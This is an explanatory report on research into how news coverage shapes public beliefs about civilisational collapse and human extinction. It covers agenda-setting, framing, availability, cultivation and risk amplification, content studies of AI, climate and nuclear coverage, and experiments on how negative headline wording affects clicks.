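# How News Coverage Shapes Public Beliefs About Civilisational Collapse and Human Extinction

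## How news could change beliefs about collapse and extinction

Most of what people believe about the chance of civilisational collapse or human extinction comes from news and social media. Researchers in psychology, communication and political science have studied the effects of such coverage since the 1970s, first on more immediate topics such as causes of death and election issues, and later on climate change, nuclear war and artificial intelligence (AI). Their findings concern three outcomes that people often confuse in public debate: how people feel, what they think is likely, and what they do. A frightening story can upset people without changing how likely they think the danger is, and those who do change their estimate may still behave as before.

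An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. The risk of a permanent worldwide tyranny would count, even though humanity would survive. Civilisational collapse is a severe, lasting breakdown of large-scale society (states, trade, power, food distribution) that people may survive. It becomes an existential catastrophe only if humanity never recovers. Some researchers, such as Schubert, Caviola and Faber in *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), use "existential risk" to mean only the risk of extinction.

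The same psychologists found that most laypeople do not sharply distinguish extinction from a disaster that leaves survivors. They adapted a thought experiment from the philosopher Derek Parfit and asked British participants to compare no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Of the 213 people who ranked no catastrophe as best and extinction as worst, only 23% thought the step from 80% to 100% was worse than the step from nothing to 80%. Parfit thought the step to 100% was worse, because only extinction ends the whole human future. A survey respondent who reports worry about "the end" may therefore have either event in mind, and a headline about one may affect beliefs about the other.

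People can roughly check their beliefs about familiar risks. They know someone who has had a stroke, and a forecaster who misjudges the rain finds out by evening. Estimates of extinction risk get no such feedback. Humanity would survive any fifty years with probability 0.995 if the risk were 1% per century, and 0.949 if it were 10%. Fifty years of survival thus favour the lower estimate by a factor of only about 1.05, and nobody would be left to observe an extinction, which would favour the higher one. The closest precedent is probably the eruption of the Toba volcano around 73,000 BCE, which on one reading of the genetic evidence left a few thousand people alive. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks*, points out that it happened before writing and is not part of historical memory. Collapse has better-documented precedents, such as the fall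 of the western Roman Empire, but those were regional, and nobody now alive went through one. People therefore learn about both risks mostly second-hand, from history, fiction, experts, and above all the news.

### From event to action

Coverage could affect people through a chain of seven steps: events, selection, framing and placement, exposure, emotion, belief, and action. Something happens, or a scientist issues a warning. Editors and ranking algorithms select it from thousands of other items. Writers frame it, presenting it so that some aspects stand out and suggest a particular reading, and editors or algorithms decide where to place it, such as on the front page or at the top of a feed. Some people then see it. They may feel something, change their estimate of the danger, and do something about it. No single kind of study covers the whole chain.

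| Kind of study | What it can test | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Content study: researchers count and classify what outlets publish | How events become selected, framed and placed stories | Whether anyone read them or changed their mind |
| Headline test: an outlet shows rival headlines for one story to different visitors | Whether framing changes exposure, through clicks | What readers believed afterwards |
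| Framing experiment: researchers assign people at random to versions of a story | Whether framing changes emotion, belief or intended action | Whether the effect lasts, and whether it appears when people choose their own news |
| Feed experiment: researchers alter what real users see | Whether exposure changes emotion, belief or behaviour | Which feature of the altered feed did the work |
| Survey | Whether people with different news habits hold different beliefs | Which causes which |
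| Polls around a surge of coverage | Whether public opinion moves when coverage does | Whether the coverage moved it, or the events behind the coverage |

Audiences also influence coverage. Editors and algorithms use readers' clicks to decide which stories to select, and headlines with negative words get slightly more clicks. Worried people may seek out worrying news. A correlation between news coverage and beliefs is therefore weak evidence that coverage changes them.

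Schubert and colleagues' data show how a randomised comparison helps identify causes. In a first survey of 183 Americans, people who expected a better future tended to consider extinction worse (a correlation of 0.51, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one). Perhaps hopes for the future make extinction seem worse. But people with optimistic personalities also judged extinction worse, so temperament could explain both answers. The researchers then randomly assigned 1,251 British participants to different versions of the question. Random assignment balances temperament, age, politics and everything else across the groups, apart from chance, so any other difference in their answers must come from the text they read. Among participants who gave the expected ranking, 77% called extinction uniquely bad when they read that survivors would have a long and wonderful future, compared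 with 23% without any prompt and 50% with a shorter addition that only drew attention to the long-term consequences.

That comparison leaves out people who ranked the outcomes in some other order, and the text they read may have influenced whether they did so. Counting everyone assigned to each version fixes this small flaw. The share is then 19% for the plain question and 39% with the long-term reminder, so the reminder still roughly doubled it.

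The British study was also preregistered, meaning that the researchers published their hypotheses and analysis plan before they collected the data. This lets readers check whether the main reported outcome is the one the researchers set out to test. The check matters because a team that measures ten unrelated outcomes, none of which the treatment affects, has a 40% chance of finding at least one "significant" result at the usual 5% threshold.

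Experimenters often report results as an effect size, most commonly Cohen's d, which is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual answers spread. Suppose that people's estimates of the chance of collapse this century have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Then d = 0.1 means that people who read a story gave estimates two points higher, on average, than people who didn't. At d = 0.2, which psychologists conventionally call small, a randomly chosen reader would give a higher estimate than a randomly chosen non-reader about 56% of the time if the answers follow a bell curve, compared with 50% if the story had no effect. An experiment needs roughly 400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2, and about 1,600 to have the same chance of detecting an effect of 0.1. The effect on a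 whole population is smaller because only some people read the story. If one person in five reads it and the readers' average estimate rises by 0.1 standard deviations, the national average rises by 0.02.

### Five accounts of how news works on beliefs

Agenda-setting is the effect of the amount and prominence of coverage on which issues people think important. Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw tested the idea during the 1968 US presidential campaign and published the result in 1972. They held that readers learn about an issue from the news and also learn how much weight to give it, based on the amount of information in a story and the story's position. In one community, the problems that uncommitted voters thought most important were the ones their media covered most. Iyengar, Peters and Kinder (1982), in *Experimental Demonstrations of the "Not-So-Minimal" Consequences of Television News*,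 described the many imitations that followed as a source of "considerable confusion". The original study had compared coverage with voters' priorities at a single time, and scholars could not agree whether the coverage had shaped those priorities or followed them.

If agenda-setting works for long-run risk, a month of front pages about extinction should lead more people to name it among society's most important problems, even if they think it no more likely than before. A poll that finds growing concern after heavy coverage would fit this account, but it would be weak evidence of what people expect to happen.

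Researchers in this tradition first studied which issues the media emphasise, and later which attributes of an issue they emphasise. Weaver, McCombs and Shaw (2004), in *Agenda-Setting Research*, describe this shift as a step towards the study of framing. Entman (1993), in *Framing*, gave the standard definition of the term. He wrote that to frame is to "select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them more salient" so as to promote a particular definition of the problem, account of its causes, moral judgement or remedy. For example, journalists who used the "cold war" frame picked out foreign civil wars as problems, traced them to communist rebels, condemned the rebels as atheistic aggressors and recommended American support for the other side. Placement, repetition and familiar symbols all make an aspect salient.

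Entman's main illustration is an experiment in which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. When one programme would save 200 for certain and the other offered a one-third chance of saving everyone, 72% took the certain option. When the same certain option was described as 400 deaths, 22% took it. People might likewise react differently to a report that humanity has a 95% chance of surviving the century than to a report that it has a 5% chance of dying out. The experiment is good evidence that wording changes what people prefer at a given level of risk. But it fixed the probabilities and measured choices, so it provides no evidence that wording changes how high people believe the risk is.

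Entman expected a frame to affect much of an audience in a similar way, but not everyone. Readers interpret a story through ideas they already hold, so they may miss a point it emphasises but notice one mentioned only once, deep in the text, if they already half believe it. Researchers studying extinction coverage will therefore misjudge what readers take from a text if they only count positive and negative words. Their survey questions also frame the issue, which can change people's answers. In work that Entman cites, majorities supported the rights of people with AIDS when the question stressed civil liberties, but supported mandatory testing when it stressed public health.

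Availability, which Tversky and Kahneman described in 1973, is the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. In one of their tests, as Yudkowsky recounts it, they asked people whether more English words begin with R or have R as their third letter. Most people chose the first position, because words like "rope" are easier to recall than words like "park", though the third position is more common. If memory of the news works in the same way, heavily reported dangers should seem more frequent than they are.

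*Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues, 1978) looked for this in people's judgements about 41 causes of death. In one experiment, 111 students and 77 members of the League of Women Voters saw pairs of causes and chose which killed more Americans. Strokes then killed 85% more people than all accidents together, yet only about a fifth of each group chose stroke. The students rated tornadoes as deadlier than asthma, although asthma killed twenty times as many people. In 1979, Barbara Combs and Paul Slovic counted how often two newspapers on opposite coasts reported causes of death in alternate months of a year. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) reports that diseases killed about sixteen times as many people as accidents, but the papers ran over three times as many articles about accidents as about diseases. People's estimates of the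 deaths from each cause correlated at about 0.70 with the number of deaths reported in the papers. With the true death toll held constant, the correlation rose to 0.89 for one paper and 0.85 for the other.

Many later writers have concluded from those two numbers that distorted news produces distorted beliefs. Slovic and colleagues were more careful, noting that public opinion about what matters might equally shape what newspapers print. Pachur (2024) raised a stronger challenge in *The perception of dramatic risks*, pointing out that nobody had tested the original pattern statistically. Pachur screened 816 articles for replications and found two that had measured both coverage and judgements, one German and one Swiss. In all three datasets, including the original American one, the media over-reported dramatic causes of death and under-reported quiet ones, but people's judgements leaned the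 same way only in the American data. Analysed together, the datasets favoured the conclusion that judgements have no such lean. The samples were small (74, 45 and 85 people), and Pachur compared the rank order of causes, which can miss subtler distortions. Still, the link from slanted coverage to slanted beliefs about death now looks much less secure than textbooks suggest. There is still good evidence that coverage itself is slanted. Media Bias Detector's *Death in the news*, a count of major US publishers' articles from 1999 to 2020, found one newspaper mention for every 323 deaths from heart disease, and about a hundred times that rate for homicide.

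How far Pachur's result applies to extinction depends on what explains it. Further analyses suggested that people judge causes of death by thinking of relatives and acquaintances, and discount what they have only read about. They can't judge extinction this way, because nobody knows anyone who died in one. They might rely on news and films instead, which would make coverage more influential here than for homicide, or they might still discount such material and have no examples to draw on. The mortality studies can't settle which is more likely. Slovic and colleagues thought that merely discussing an improbable hazard could make it easier to imagine, and so seem riskier, whatever the evidence showed. They also noted that purchases of earthquake insurance jump after a quake and then fall steadily as memories fade, which is a reason to expect short-lived effects.

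Cultivation works more slowly. George Gerbner and Larry Gross proposed in 1976 that years of violent television gradually lead heavy viewers to see the world as more threatening than it is, a "mean world". In *The Influence of Doomscrolling on Mental Health*, Sharpe, Tyndall and colleagues apply the idea to doomscrolling, the compulsive reading of distressing material online, but note that Gerbner and Gross were describing passive audiences with a few channels, whereas a modern user's behaviour shapes the feed. On this account, single stories hardly matter, but someone who has absorbed a decade of wars, crimes and failing institutions should come to feel that society is getting worse, even if none of those stories mentioned the end of civilisation. This is hard to prove because researchers cannot easily assign people to ten years of grim television. The evidence comes mostly from comparisons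 of heavy and light users, and anxious people may choose grimmer news in the first place. Most of the seventeen studies that Sharpe and colleagues reviewed were surveys taken at one time. The one experiment among them tested a remedy, "kindness-scrolling", which had only short-term effects on mood.

In 1988 Roger Kasperson and colleagues proposed a theory called the social amplification of risk, which shifted attention from the individual to society. They compared information about a hazard to a signal that passes through many stations, such as scientists, reporters, officials, campaigners and friends, each of which can strengthen or weaken it. The response then has consequences, such as new laws, lost sales or distrust of an industry, and these become news in turn. Slovic and colleagues describe a case that fits this pattern, although it predates the theory. In the 1970s, researchers who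 worked on recombinant DNA (genetic material combined from different organisms) publicly raised the remote possibility of newly created organisms escaping and spreading. They earned praise at first, but then the debate grew heated, the most frightening scenarios got the most publicity, many participants forgot that the danger was hypothetical, and the scientists who had issued the warning came under attack. This is limited evidence because it is a single case with no comparison.

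Under the amplification account, public concern about extinction could be much higher or much lower than expert assessment, depending on who passes the warning on. Researchers can learn only a limited amount from testing this account, because they can describe either outcome afterwards as amplification or attenuation. But the account does give a reason to doubt that experiments with single readers capture the full effect of news, since those readers have no chance to repeat the story to anyone.

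### Two opposite errors

A steady supply of bad news may lead people to overestimate general decline, as cultivation theory suggests. The same people may also underestimate the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened, because no example comes to mind (the availability heuristic).

Yudkowsky draws on research about floods to argue that people may underestimate the risk of extinction because humanity has never experienced it. The geographer Robert Kates reported in 1962 that people on flood plains treated the worst flood they had recently experienced as the upper limit of what they needed to worry about. Dams and levees made this worse. They stopped the small floods, so people took fewer precautions, and the rare large flood then did so much damage that average yearly losses rose. Yudkowsky infers that experience of small hazards generally limits the hazards people imagine. Applying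 this to extinction is an extrapolation. Schubert and colleagues attribute a version of this argument to others, and mention two surveys in which slight majorities did not expect humanity ever to go extinct.

Extinction could have any of several causes, and people tend to underestimate the chance that at least one of several unlikely events will happen. If seven independent events each have a 10% chance of happening, the chance that at least one happens is 52%. News rarely presents this combined risk, because reporters need a particular asteroid or virus to write about. Detail makes a story more believable, even though each added detail makes it less probable. Vivid coverage of one cause could therefore raise people's estimate of the risk from that cause while their estimate of the risk from all causes together stays too low.

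People who have read at length about one threat to humanity may assign too little probability to threats they have not read about. An experiment by Slovic and colleagues found a similar error in judgements about cars. They gave students a diagram of reasons why a car might fail to start and asked what share of failures each would cause. Some students saw a version without the branches for the starter, the ignition and mischief. Their estimate for "all other problems" should have risen from 8% to 47% to absorb the missing causes, but it only doubled. Professional mechanics with about fifteen years' experience did almost as badly.

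Researchers can check people's estimates for causes of death against death certificates. For extinction, they can compare estimates only with expert judgement, which Slovic and colleagues also give reasons to treat with caution. When seven internationally known engineers each gave a range that they thought had a 50% chance of containing the height at which an embankment would fail, none of the ranges contained it. An experiment can therefore show that a news story raised or lowered people's estimates of extinction risk, and by how much, but usually not whether it made those estimates more accurate.

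### How small a risk deserves attention

A risk's low probability does not settle whether the public should hear about it. In *Big bang, low bar*, Price (2024) defends a rule from safety engineering that the worse a possible outcome is, the less likely it has to be before anyone may ignore it. Price, a philosopher at Cambridge, was responding to a 2023 *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday while AI was already doing harm. Price argues that the burden of proof should depend on how bad each kind of mistake would be. A criminal court requires strong proof from the prosecution because convicting an innocent person is so bad, while an emergency room accepts many false alarms so that it misses few heart attacks. Price likens extinction to the emergency room because eight billion lives are at stake, and concludes that the burden of proof falls on those who want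 to set the concern aside.

Price uses commercial aviation to give a sense of scale. With about 100,000 flights a day and three serious accidents a year, there is roughly one accident per ten million flights. Price offers this rate as a very crude upper bound on the acceptable risk from a technology that threatened the human species. Even at that level, the expected loss would be 800 lives, counting only people now alive. The figure conveys an order of magnitude at best, because Price does not specify whether a single flight corresponds to a year, a decade or one new AI system.

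Price considers the objection that such a rule would let anyone command attention by describing a large enough disaster, which philosophers call Pascal's mugging. Price replies that we have to rely on experts to filter such claims, and that many leading scientists put the probability of disaster from AI far above the tiny values that create the problem. Critics can fairly answer that these judgements have no track record, but that uncertainty also weakens the case for confidently dismissing the risk. When participants in one of Slovic and colleagues' studies gave odds of at least a million to one that they had picked the more common of two causes of death, they were right 90% of the time. Someone who rules out extinction on intuition alone therefore has little basis for claiming to be wrong less than once in ten million times.

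Price's rule concerns attention, so people can accept it and still think the event very unlikely. An editor could follow it by running a prominent story about a one-in-a-thousand risk and giving that number in the first line. If agenda-setting works as McCombs and Shaw supposed, readers would conclude that the risk matters, as the editor intended. If availability works as Slovic and colleagues feared, some readers would also come to believe that the risk is much higher than one in a thousand. Researchers can tell whether coverage has both effects only if they ask about importance and likelihood separately.

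## What news coverage of civilisational threats contains

News stories about AI carry a cautionary lesson more often in North America than in China, India or the Middle East, according to *The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026). The study covers 12,924 English-language articles that twelve news organisations published between January 2022 and September 2024. About 8,900 were mainly about AI. The rest came up in the same search but had a different main subject, and served as a comparison group.

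Earlier studies mostly counted topics or emotional words. Piper and Pearman asked two language models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, to state the moral of each story in one sentence and then reduce it to one to three keywords. They classed a story as cautionary if any keyword was on a list of thirteen, including "risk", "safety", "privacy", "fairness" and "trust". This measure shows whether a story urges care, but not how large a danger it describes, since a story about protecting patients' records and one about human extinction could both count as cautionary.

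Cautionary morals were 15 percentage points more common in the North American AI articles than in those from the other regions. The North American articles were also more negative about AI (33%, compared with 13–15% elsewhere), but the comparison articles from the same newspapers were even more negative (41%). When Piper and Pearman adjusted for tone, the gap in cautionary morals shrank to 5 points, and the difference from the Middle East disappeared. They concluded that North American caution about AI mostly goes along with generally negative reporting.

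Pairs of human raters checked the coding by judging the keywords for 100 articles, without knowing which model had produced them. They found 96% of GPT-4o's keywords and 82% of Gemini's at least moderately relevant. This is a lenient test, since many keywords could be relevant to the same story. The two models' lists of most common keywords overlapped only modestly. Piper and Pearman also varied the wording of the prompts and repeated the analysis leaving out one newspaper at a time. The adjusted gap stayed between 3.9 and 6.3 points.

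The regional difference is better supported than the explanation for it. Piper and Pearman used the same models to label each story's tone and moral, and a story that warns of harm will usually get a negative tone label, so adjusting for tone removes part of the difference that needs explaining. The tone prompts in the paper's appendix are about how a story represents AI, rather than how negative the story is. If Piper and Pearman used those prompts on the comparison articles too, the 41% is a poor measure of general negativity. Only two newspapers represent China, one of them the state-owned *China Daily*, and English-language papers may differ from what most people in China or India read. The sample also ends two years before the surge in AI coverage of September 2026.

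### How often AI stories mention extinction

News stories about AI's harms rarely mention existential risk. In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) used GPT-4o to identify the harms described in online news from 27 countries. Of the 16,312 articles that reported at least one harm, 7.2% mentioned an existential risk, a category that covered the end of the human race, loss of control leading to war, and AI acting against human interests. Half mentioned societal risks such as job losses and election deception, and a third mentioned legal and rights-related risks such as privacy violations and discrimination. Existential risk appeared in just under 3% of all 42,853 AI articles in the sample.

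Mentions of existential risk follow a different regional pattern from caution in general. They appeared in 9.0% of the European and Middle Eastern articles about harms and 6.7% of the North American ones. Right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risk somewhat more often than left-leaning ones (9.1% and 6.8%).

These percentages are rough. The researchers could retrieve only about a quarter of the articles they had identified, largely because of paywalls and dead links. A manual review of 1,060 descriptions of harms found that GPT-4o had put about 15% in a plainly wrong category. Such errors distort small categories most. If GPT-4o wrongly applied the existential label to 2% of the articles about other harms, those mistakes would make up about a quarter of the existential total.

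Paywalls were an even bigger problem for *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), a six-country study by the same team, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos. It retrieved 17.5% of the articles it sought. In those articles, socioeconomic and environmental risks were the most common, although right-leaning American outlets gave the most attention to misuse by malicious actors.

News coverage of AI used to be more positive. *Landscape of Generative AI in Global News* (2024) cites one analysis that found mostly positive reporting across several news organisations from 1956 to 2018, and another that found the *New York Times* consistently optimistic over thirty years. Coverage seems to have changed after ChatGPT was released in November 2022. In *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024), Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund found that coverage focused more on risk after the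 release, and that explicit warnings made up a much larger share of it. Unspecified references to "AI risks", which a reader could take to mean anything from lost jobs to extinction, also became more common.

### Counts for other threats

The evidence on other threats is patchier, and researchers have rarely counted coverage of the catastrophe itself. A Carnegie Endowment (2015) analysis found 861 editorials and 292 articles on nuclear issues over twelve years in leading American newspapers and foreign-policy journals. That is about 72 editorials a year across all the newspapers, which published more than twice as much on climate change. "Nuclear issues" covers much more than nuclear war, so the number of pieces about war must be smaller. Guo, Duan and Yang (2025) examined whether 2,868 articles about the war in Ukraine, from one American, one British and one Chinese newspaper, presented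 nuclear weapons as valuable. Their count doesn't measure how often the papers raised the possibility of nuclear war.

News coverage of climate change is the best documented. According to Climate Matters' *Addressing Misconceptions About News Media Coverage of Climate Change*, the topic has consistently accounted for less than 3% of articles in a set of American outlets and less than 2% in a German set. Most of those articles used neutral terms. "Climate crisis" had become more common, but "climate emergency" and similar phrases remained rare. The amount of coverage also rises and falls. In the 22 years that the Media and Climate Change Observatory (MeCCO) has tracked global coverage, 2025 ranked tenth by volume.

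There seems to be no published figure for the share of climate coverage that concerns tipping points, the thresholds beyond which climate change could become drastic and irreversible. *Tipping Points and Climate Change* (2018) traces how the metaphor changed meaning as it passed between scientists and journalists.

Studies of disease coverage follow outbreaks that are already under way. *Threat Amplified, Blame Restrained* (2026) found that during the 2026 measles epidemic in Bangladesh, the share of negative headlines rose from 56% in March to 88% in June, although daily cases had peaked in May. The March and June figures are each based on only 32 headlines. Such studies are weak evidence of how often newspapers discuss a future pandemic that could threaten civilisation, and there seems to be no count of that, or of asteroid coverage. No study appears to have measured coverage of all these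 threats in the same outlets with the same coding rules, so nobody can say with confidence which gets the most attention.

### Whether the news has become more negative

Headlines in popular American outlets became more negative between 2000 and 2019. *Longitudinal analysis of sentiment and emotion in news media headlines* (Rozado, Hughes and Halberstadt, 2022) used language models to label 23 million headlines from 47 outlets. The share expressing fear rose by 150% and the share expressing anger by 104%, while the share that were emotionally neutral fell by 30%. The decline in tone seemed to speed up around 2010. Some outlets, such as Breitbart, did not exist in 2000, but headlines also became more negative in the 18 outlets with continuous records.

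The tone model's labels matched those of human raters on 75% of a test sample, and the raters agreed with one another on 80%. Errors at that rate would tend to make a trend look smaller. If a model mislabels a quarter of the positive headlines and a quarter of the negative ones, a real rise of ten percentage points in negative headlines will appear as a rise of five. The errors could create a false trend only if they changed over time, for example if headlines became more conversational and the model tended to label that style as negative. The emotion labels are much less reliable. They matched the human labels only 39% of the time, compared with 14% for random guessing, and the raters agreed with one another on only 36%. Averaging over a million headlines a year removes much of the random error, but the 150% rise in fear is still better treated as evidence that fear rose than as a measure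 of how much.

Newer studies do not find the same decline everywhere. In *Stable Sentiment and Persistent Dynamics in U.S. Economic News over 45 Years*, Rocha (2026) used a daily index of economic news from 24 newspapers and found that the average balance of positive and negative coverage had stayed broadly stable since 1980. Good and bad spells had become longer, however, with the bad ones tending to outlast the good. *Characterizing Linguistic Shifts in Croatian News via Diachronic Word Embeddings* (2025) found more positive news in recent periods, along with a slight rise in negative headlines.

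Outlets' social media posts look milder still. Talaga, Batorski and Wojcieszak (2025), in *Negative news posts are less prevalent and generate lower user engagement*, classified 6.1 million Facebook posts by 97 news organisations in the United States and five European countries. They estimated that only 12.6% were negative, and that American political posts were less negative than those elsewhere. Piper and Pearman compared North America with Asia and the Middle East, which may explain why their findings seem to differ. The comparison also depends on the subject, as Talaga and colleagues cite research on COVID-19 in which 91% of American coverage was negative, compared with 54% elsewhere.

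Studies also define "negative" differently. Rozado and colleagues used a model that classified every headline as either positive or negative, so even a neutral report of a committee meeting counted as one or the other. Talaga and colleagues could count a similar post as non-negative. Percentages from different studies are therefore a poor measure of how negative the news is overall.

Stefan Geiß and colleagues studied *The Times* of London from 1785 to 2020 and concluded that crisis language had grown much faster than the number of crises, according to Norwegian SciTech News' *Increase in media coverage of crises* (2024). They found more than 1,000 crises that set off major waves of news, about four a year, but identified them from the newspaper's own coverage rather than from an independent record of events. The pattern may not be universal. *The Mediated Construction of Crises* (2024) found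 no steady rise in "crisis" headlines in five Swiss newspapers between 1998 and 2020, only peaks around the 2008 financial crash and COVID-19.

### Reported deaths and actual deaths

Coverage of causes of death can be checked more reliably, because official statistics count deaths independently. Our World in Data's *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (2025) compared American deaths in 2023 with articles in the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and Fox News. Heart disease and cancer caused 56% of the deaths from the fifteen causes studied but received 7% of the coverage, while homicide and terrorism together received more than half. The three outlets differed little despite their different politics, and a check against more than 200 American news sources gave similar results.

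The ratio for terrorism is the most striking but also the least reliable. Terrorism's share of coverage in the *New York Times* was over 18,000 times its share of deaths, but it killed only 16 people in the United States that year. With 160 deaths and the same coverage, the ratio would have been about 1,800. *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (Acisu, 2025) explains in its notes on method that the count also includes articles about terrorism in foreign conflicts, while the deaths are American only. An earlier analysis of the *New York Times* and the *Guardian*, which Nieman Lab (2019) reported, put the ratio at 3,900. The exact multiple means little, but all of these ratios support the conclusion that newspapers greatly over-report terrorism relative to the deaths it causes.

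Our World in Data explains the imbalance in coverage by noting that almost 2,000 Americans die of heart disease every day, so a headline about it would be the same tomorrow as today. A murder or a plane crash is new each time and comes with a story about particular people.

### Working back from the news to the world

The selection of stories can mislead a reader even when every story is true. Suppose 1,000 developments take place in a year, 100 of them bad and 900 good. If news outlets report half of the bad ones and 5% of the good ones, they will run 50 stories about bad developments and 45 about good ones. A reader who treats the news as a fair sample will conclude that about 53% of developments are bad, when the true figure is 10%.

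Someone who knows how often good and bad developments are reported can correct for the distortion. If half of bad developments are reported, 50 bad stories imply 100 bad developments. If one in twenty good developments is reported, 45 good stories imply 900 good ones. Bad developments are therefore 10% of the total, although 53% of the stories are bad. Even a rough correction helps. A reader who thinks bad developments are only five times as likely to make the news as good ones, instead of ten times, will estimate that about 18% of developments are bad.

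No such correction exists for human extinction. The method divides the number of reported cases by the share of cases that outlets report. Human extinction has never happened, so the result is zero whether the risk this century is one in ten or one in a billion. Readers instead see warnings, forecasts and close calls. To turn a count of warnings into a probability, they would need to know how often such warnings come before an extinction, but the record can only include warnings that extinction did not follow. If the number of warnings doubles, the danger may have grown, or editors may have become more interested in it. Estimates of the risk have to come from other evidence, such as the rate of past asteroid impacts or an analysis of how a nuclear war might start.

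The naive reader in the example is also an assumption. Content studies count articles, so they cannot show what real readers conclude, and Pachur's reanalysis suggests that people may discount what they have only read about. Researchers sometimes overlook this limit. The abstract of Marinache's *Media representations of nuclear threats during the Russian invasion of Ukraine* describes coverage as creating urgency and potentially leading to mass panic, but the study analysed the content of 190 Romanian articles and involved no readers. Our World in Data cites a survey in which 33% of Americans who often followed local crime news were extremely concerned about crime, compared with 10% of those who rarely did. People in dangerous neighbourhoods have good reason both to worry and to follow crime news, so the survey does not show whether following crime news makes people more worried. Research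 on public attitudes to AI rarely examines news content. Of the 251 works reviewed in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025), only 3.2% analysed news media.

### In defence of bad news

Negative coverage may be accurate. In June 2026, 88% of Bangladeshi headlines about measles were negative. Cases had fallen from their peak, but there were still nearly a thousand a day, and more than 600 people had died. Climate Matters similarly argues that the growing use of "climate crisis" acknowledges real damage and is not alarmism. Counting negative words cannot show whether coverage is too negative, because that depends on how bad the situation is.

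Unrepresentative bad news can also be a useful warning. In the invented example, the outlets' 95 stories alerted readers to 50 of the year's 100 bad developments. If those stories had matched the real proportions, they would have covered only nine or ten. Our World in Data accepts that coverage need not match the distribution of deaths, though it would prefer a smaller gap. This defence of unrepresentative coverage is strongest for dangers that people can still prevent, which include most of the proposed routes to extinction. But space and attention are limited, and Geiß argues that constant crisis coverage crowds out slower problems, such as the widening gap between rich and poor.

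## Why clicks and engagement ranking favour bad news

Some of the slant towards bad news may come from readers. Many online publishers test several headlines for the same story and keep the one that gets the most clicks. If readers click on negative headlines more often, publishers will tend to keep those, even when their editors would prefer more positive ones.

The American website Upworthy, which launched in 2012, became famous for this method. Its editors commonly had to propose 25 headlines for a story, and the site tested the most promising ones. It showed each visitor one version at random and recorded whether the visitor clicked. Visitors could read the article only after clicking, so its quality could not affect the result. A version's click-through rate is its number of clicks divided by the number of times the site showed it, called impressions.

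Each test was fairly small. *LOLA* (2024), a study of faster ways to find the best headline, reports averages of 3,569 impressions and 54 clicks per version, a click rate of 1.52%. At that size, two equally good headlines would often differ by ten clicks or more by chance. Researchers can detect small effects only by pooling thousands of tests.

### The effect of one more negative word

*Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023) analysed 22,743 headline tests that Upworthy ran between January 2013 and April 2015. The tests covered about 105,000 headline versions, 370 million impressions and 5.7 million clicks. In a headline of average length, about fifteen words, each additional negative word was associated with a 2.3% higher click-through rate, and each additional positive word with a 1.0% lower rate.

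These percentages are relative to a very low click rate, which averaged about 1.5%. At that rate, 100,000 impressions brought about 1,540 clicks, and one more negative word would add about 35. (In the 12,448 tests the researchers kept, where the headline varied, the average rate was 1.39%, which makes the gain about 32 clicks.) In a single test of average size, the gain is roughly one click. An editor who always ran whichever headline got more clicks would therefore choose the more negative of two otherwise equal headlines only about 55% of the time. Over a thousand such choices, the more negative headline would still win about 100 more times than the other.

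The statistical evidence for this small effect is strong. Robertson and colleagues developed their method on a separate, smaller set of tests, and received the main data only after the journal had accepted their analysis plan. The paper combines the work of two research groups that had independently reached almost identical results from the same archive. Changing the list of negative words made little difference to the result.

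Matias (2024), one of the researchers who published the archive, reported that 22% of its tests probably had faulty randomisation. The likely cause was a cache, a server that keeps copies of web pages to cope with heavy traffic. It seems to have stored one version of a page and shown it to everyone until the copy expired, so the headline people saw depended on when they arrived. Robertson and colleagues repeated their analysis without the suspect tests, and the findings barely changed.

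A harder problem is that negative headlines may differ from the others in ways unrelated to negativity, because Upworthy randomised which headline each visitor saw but its editors chose the words. In one test, a headline about a woman whose boss tries to silence her after a rape at work had a click-through rate of 0.92%, and one asking supporters of the troops to give up twelve minutes had 0.21%. The first is more negative, but it is also more specific and tells the reader what the story is about. Robertson and colleagues adjusted for length and reading difficulty, but not for differences like these. It is therefore safer to read the 2.3% as a description of how more negative headlines performed than as an estimate of what an editor would gain by adding a negative word. Length was also more strongly associated with clicks than negativity was. Headlines that were one standard deviation longer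 had about 4% higher odds of a click, compared with 1.5% for those with a one standard deviation larger share of negative words.

### Fear words lost clicks

A headline about human extinction is likely to contain words that people associate with fear, so the results for each emotion matter more here than the overall figure. Robertson and colleagues predicted that words associated with fear, anger and sadness would attract clicks and that joyful words would reduce them. They were right about sadness and joy. A one standard deviation increase in sadness words raised the odds of a click by 0.7%, and the same increase in joy words lowered them by 0.9%. The result for anger was inconclusive. But the same increase in fear words lowered the odds by 0.7%, or about eleven clicks per 100,000 impressions.

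So fearful headlines did slightly worse, although negative headlines did slightly better. The most common negative words in the data were "wrong", "bad" and "awful", which express disapproval but don't necessarily point to danger, so Upworthy's readers may have been drawn more to stories about something shameful than to stories about threats.

The fear result also needs care, because the researchers left out headlines with no emotional words and scored the rest by the share of their emotional words that belonged to each emotion. Their estimate therefore compares fear words with other emotional words, such as those for trust or surprise, and doesn't show how a frightening headline would do against an unemotional one. The word lists were also crude. When eight people rated a sample of headlines for fear, their ratings correlated at only 0.29 with the word-list scores. Such errors usually make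 an effect look smaller, so the true penalty for fear could be larger. But a word list can't distinguish a headline that frightens people from one that mentions fear in passing.

Upworthy's stories were mostly about social issues, entertainment and people's lives. The researchers sorted them into broad topics, none of which was about disasters or the long-run future. Negative wording increased clicks most in stories about government and the economy, the topic closest to civilisational collapse. The researchers did not report results for fear separately by topic.

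### Whether other sites show the same pattern

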